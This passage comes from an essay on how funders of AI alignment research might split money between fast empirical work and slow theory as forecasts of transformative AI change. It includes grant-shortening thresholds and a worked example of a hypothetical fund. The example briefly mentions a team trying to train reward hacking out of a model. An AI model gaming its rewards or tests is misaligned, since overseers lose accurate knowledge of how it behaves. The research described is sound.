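ARIA then moved the money towards theory. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann reports that ARIA put the £18 million into the tools, which she describes as "long-horizon technical bets". The programme ends in 2027, which is a short horizon by the standards of agent foundations. Still, ARIA responded to faster AI progress by dropping work that AI companies were likely to do anyway and spending more on foundations that AI systems could use and extend. It is too early to know whether this was a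 good decision, but a funder who cut the slowest work whenever forecasts shortened would have done the opposite.

### When to shorten a protected grant

ARIA's decisions suggest that funders should apply a new forecast to new grants first, and to existing grants only if the change is large. They could judge whether it is large by comparing a project's current prospects with those it had when they approved it.

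If a five-year project has a 30 percent chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, the yearly risk of arrival is about 21 percent. If two years pass without transformative AI, the chance of finishing in time rises to 49 percent, with three years of work and 60 percent of the money left. The chance of finishing in time per remaining dollar would be lower than at the start only if the yearly risk for those three years exceeded 44 percent.

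| Time since the grant began | Chance of finishing if the yearly risk stays at 21 percent | Yearly risk at which to reconsider the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 38% | 30% |
| 2 years | 49% | 44% |
| 3 years | 62% | 65% |

These limits assume that the project is on schedule. If it still needs four years of work and money after two years, the limit is 30 percent, as if it had just finished its first year. A group that falls behind therefore has less protection from bad news, even without a separate penalty for the delay.

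If public AI systems can already do most of the remaining work, the funder should pay the group to direct and check those systems. If developers are about to stop changing their methods, the deadline should be the date they stop rather than the arrival of transformative AI, because a theorem can protect people only if developers use it.

A group whose project passes the limit should get some final months to prepare its agenda for AI systems, as in Nesov's proposed hand-off. Often it should do this much earlier. The usual reason for waiting is that the write-up will go out of date, but a group that writes first loses only the time it later spends on updates. Let *q* be the chance that the hand-off comes in the next quarter, *H* the value of having the agenda written up by then, and *u* the value of the research time that updating will take. Writing now is better when

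*q* × *H* > *u*.

Suppose a good write-up is worth as much as two years of further research, and updating it will take half a quarter. The group should write now if *q* is above 6.25 percent a quarter, or about 23 percent a year. If the write-up is worth only one year of research, the threshold rises to about 41 percent a year. A write-up will be more valuable for a long-running agenda with many known failures to pass on than for one that has just started.

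### A $10 million fund over three years

A hypothetical fund shows how these rules work together. It has $10 million, its slow projects have a survival probability of 0.3, and other funders spend $95 million on fast work and $5 million on slow work, as before. Its directors think slow work is a third as promising as fast work, so they put $5 million into each.

Two theory groups receive protected grants of $400,000 a year for five years. One is the hypothetical group that needs a third mathematician. The other is looking for conditions under which one AI system can reliably check another's work. The fund sets aside the $4 million at the start, so that neither group depends on the fund's later fundraising, and keeps another $1 million in reserve for the slow work. For the fast work, it gives six teams $250,000 each and announces that it expects to stop funding about two of them.

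In the first year, one team tries to train reward hacking out of a model. The team has nine months to cut the rate of misbehaviour on unseen tests from 30 to 15 percent, but only gets it down to 24. The fund stops the project, recovers the unspent $50,000, and pays the lead researcher $75,000 for six months to look for a new idea. The other five teams meet their targets. The directors had expected two failures, so they ask whether those targets were too easy. The first theory group spends nine months looking for a mathematician, which its grant allows.

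In the second year, the five successful teams get $300,000 each. The researcher from the stopped project also gets $300,000, and now wants to find out why the remedy worked in familiar settings but failed elsewhere. The theory group finds its counterexample, which settles one of its listed questions, and moves on to a different approach.

At the end of that year, a new model solves several open problems in learning theory, and forecasters raise the yearly risk from 21 to 35 percent. The protected grants are two years old, so their limit is 44 percent, and both continue. A year earlier, the same estimate would have exceeded their 30 percent limit, and the fund would have paid both groups to write up their work and then ended the grants. A new five-year project would now have only a 12 percent chance of finishing in time, so the fund decides not to start any more.

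If the hand-off is as likely as the deadline, the new risk is also above the 23 percent threshold for writing up an agenda. In the third year, the fund spends $400,000 of its reserve on helping both groups record their failed approaches and state their open problems in a form that a computer can check. Another $300,000 buys access to AI models so the groups can test whether the notes help. The fast money pays for $1.5 million of new tests for judging research by AI systems, because AI agents can now do much of the experimental work. The first theory group proves its theorem about toy systems.

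| | Fast work | Two protected groups | Reserve for slow work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $1.525 million | $0.8 million | None |
| Year 2 | $1.8 million | $0.8 million | None |
| Year 3 | $1.5 million | $0.8 million | $0.7 million |
| Left after year 3 | $0.175 million | $1.6 million, already promised | $0.3 million |

After three years, the directors still don't know whether either theory group will produce anything useful. They do have six sets of fast results, a written agenda from each group that other people or AI systems could continue, and enough money to keep their promise for two more years.

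### Protecting weak work

A group that will never succeed can still keep its funding for five years if it is pleasant to visit and settles a few minor questions. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) emphasises that staged grants work well at promoting productive use of the money, which is a reason to hold back part of a long grant until a review.

Whether a review saves money depends mainly on how many good projects it stops by mistake. Suppose a funder supports ten five-year projects, of which three would succeed. Without a review, it funds 50 project-years, or about 17 per success. If a review after two years stops half of the seven projects that would fail and keeps all three good ones, the funder supports about 13 project-years per success. If the review keeps only 60 percent of the good ones on average, that figure rises to about 20, which is worse than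 with no review. The review breaks even when it keeps about 74 percent of the good projects. The true threshold would be higher, because this calculation ignores researchers who choose safer projects to pass the review.

Ordinary reviewers might not do well enough. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 funding periods of standard NIH grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, such as whether a grant's papers had extreme results or moved away from the scientist's earlier work. On every measure, the riskiest tenth of grants won renewal 4 to 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth. The penalty was larger in newer areas of research and for less experienced scientists, and much of alignment theory is new work by less experienced researchers.

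Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some extra scrutiny of risky work may be justified, and they can't tell from their data how many rejected projects would have succeeded. They think the penalty may be excessive in novel fields, partly because when risky grants were renewed, patents cited their papers more often. This favours judging a slow alignment project by kill criteria that the group and the funder agree on at the start, rather than by a general vote on whether the work still looks promising.

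### Reacting to noisy forecasts

Any rule that depends on forecasts will sometimes react to a wrong one. The AI Futures Project's forecasters changed their minds a lot between August and November 2026, and they could do so again. A false alarm is especially harmful to theory, because a group that took nine months to hire one mathematician can't quickly reassemble after it breaks up.

Suppose a funder checks the forecasts every quarter, and each check has a 10 percent chance of falsely signaling that a grant should end. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 88 percent. If the funder acts only after two alarms in a row, the chance of wrongly ending the grant is 16 percent. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but forecasting errors often persist for longer than a quarter. The funder should therefore also require evidence from more than one source, counting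 three forecasts that rely on the same METR investigation as one.

Waiting for a second alarm delays the response by three months, which matters if the first was right. A funder can limit the harm from this delay by responding to the first alarm with steps that are easy to reverse, such as delaying new five-year grants and asking existing groups to update their notes. It should dissolve a group only if the evidence persists. Dalrymple similarly waited for several surprising models in a row, and even then ARIA cancelled a stage that had not begun.

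### Donors who can fund only one project

A donor with $200,000 can't support two theory groups and six fast teams, but only the field as a whole needs a balanced portfolio. If 50 such donors each split their money evenly between fast and slow work, every grant would be $100,000, which may be too little to pay one researcher for a year. If 25 of them funded only fast projects and the other 25 funded only slow ones, the overall split would be the same and each grant could be $200,000.

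Funders need to coordinate how they split money between fast and slow work. For example, ten foundations with $10 million each might all see that the field spends $95 million on fast work and $5 million on slow work. With equally promising work and a survival probability of 0.3, each would be right to put its whole budget into slow work if it were the only newcomer. If all ten do so, slow work gets $105 million out of $200 million. It should get about $46 million, which would take only four of the foundations. Funders can avoid this by announcing their plans before committing money, or by giving through a shared fund that tracks the total.

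A shared fund also makes it easier to commit money for several years. Ten donors who each pay $200,000 into it at the start can guarantee a group $400,000 a year for five years. If a different pair of donors paid each year instead, the group would depend on the later donors keeping their promises.
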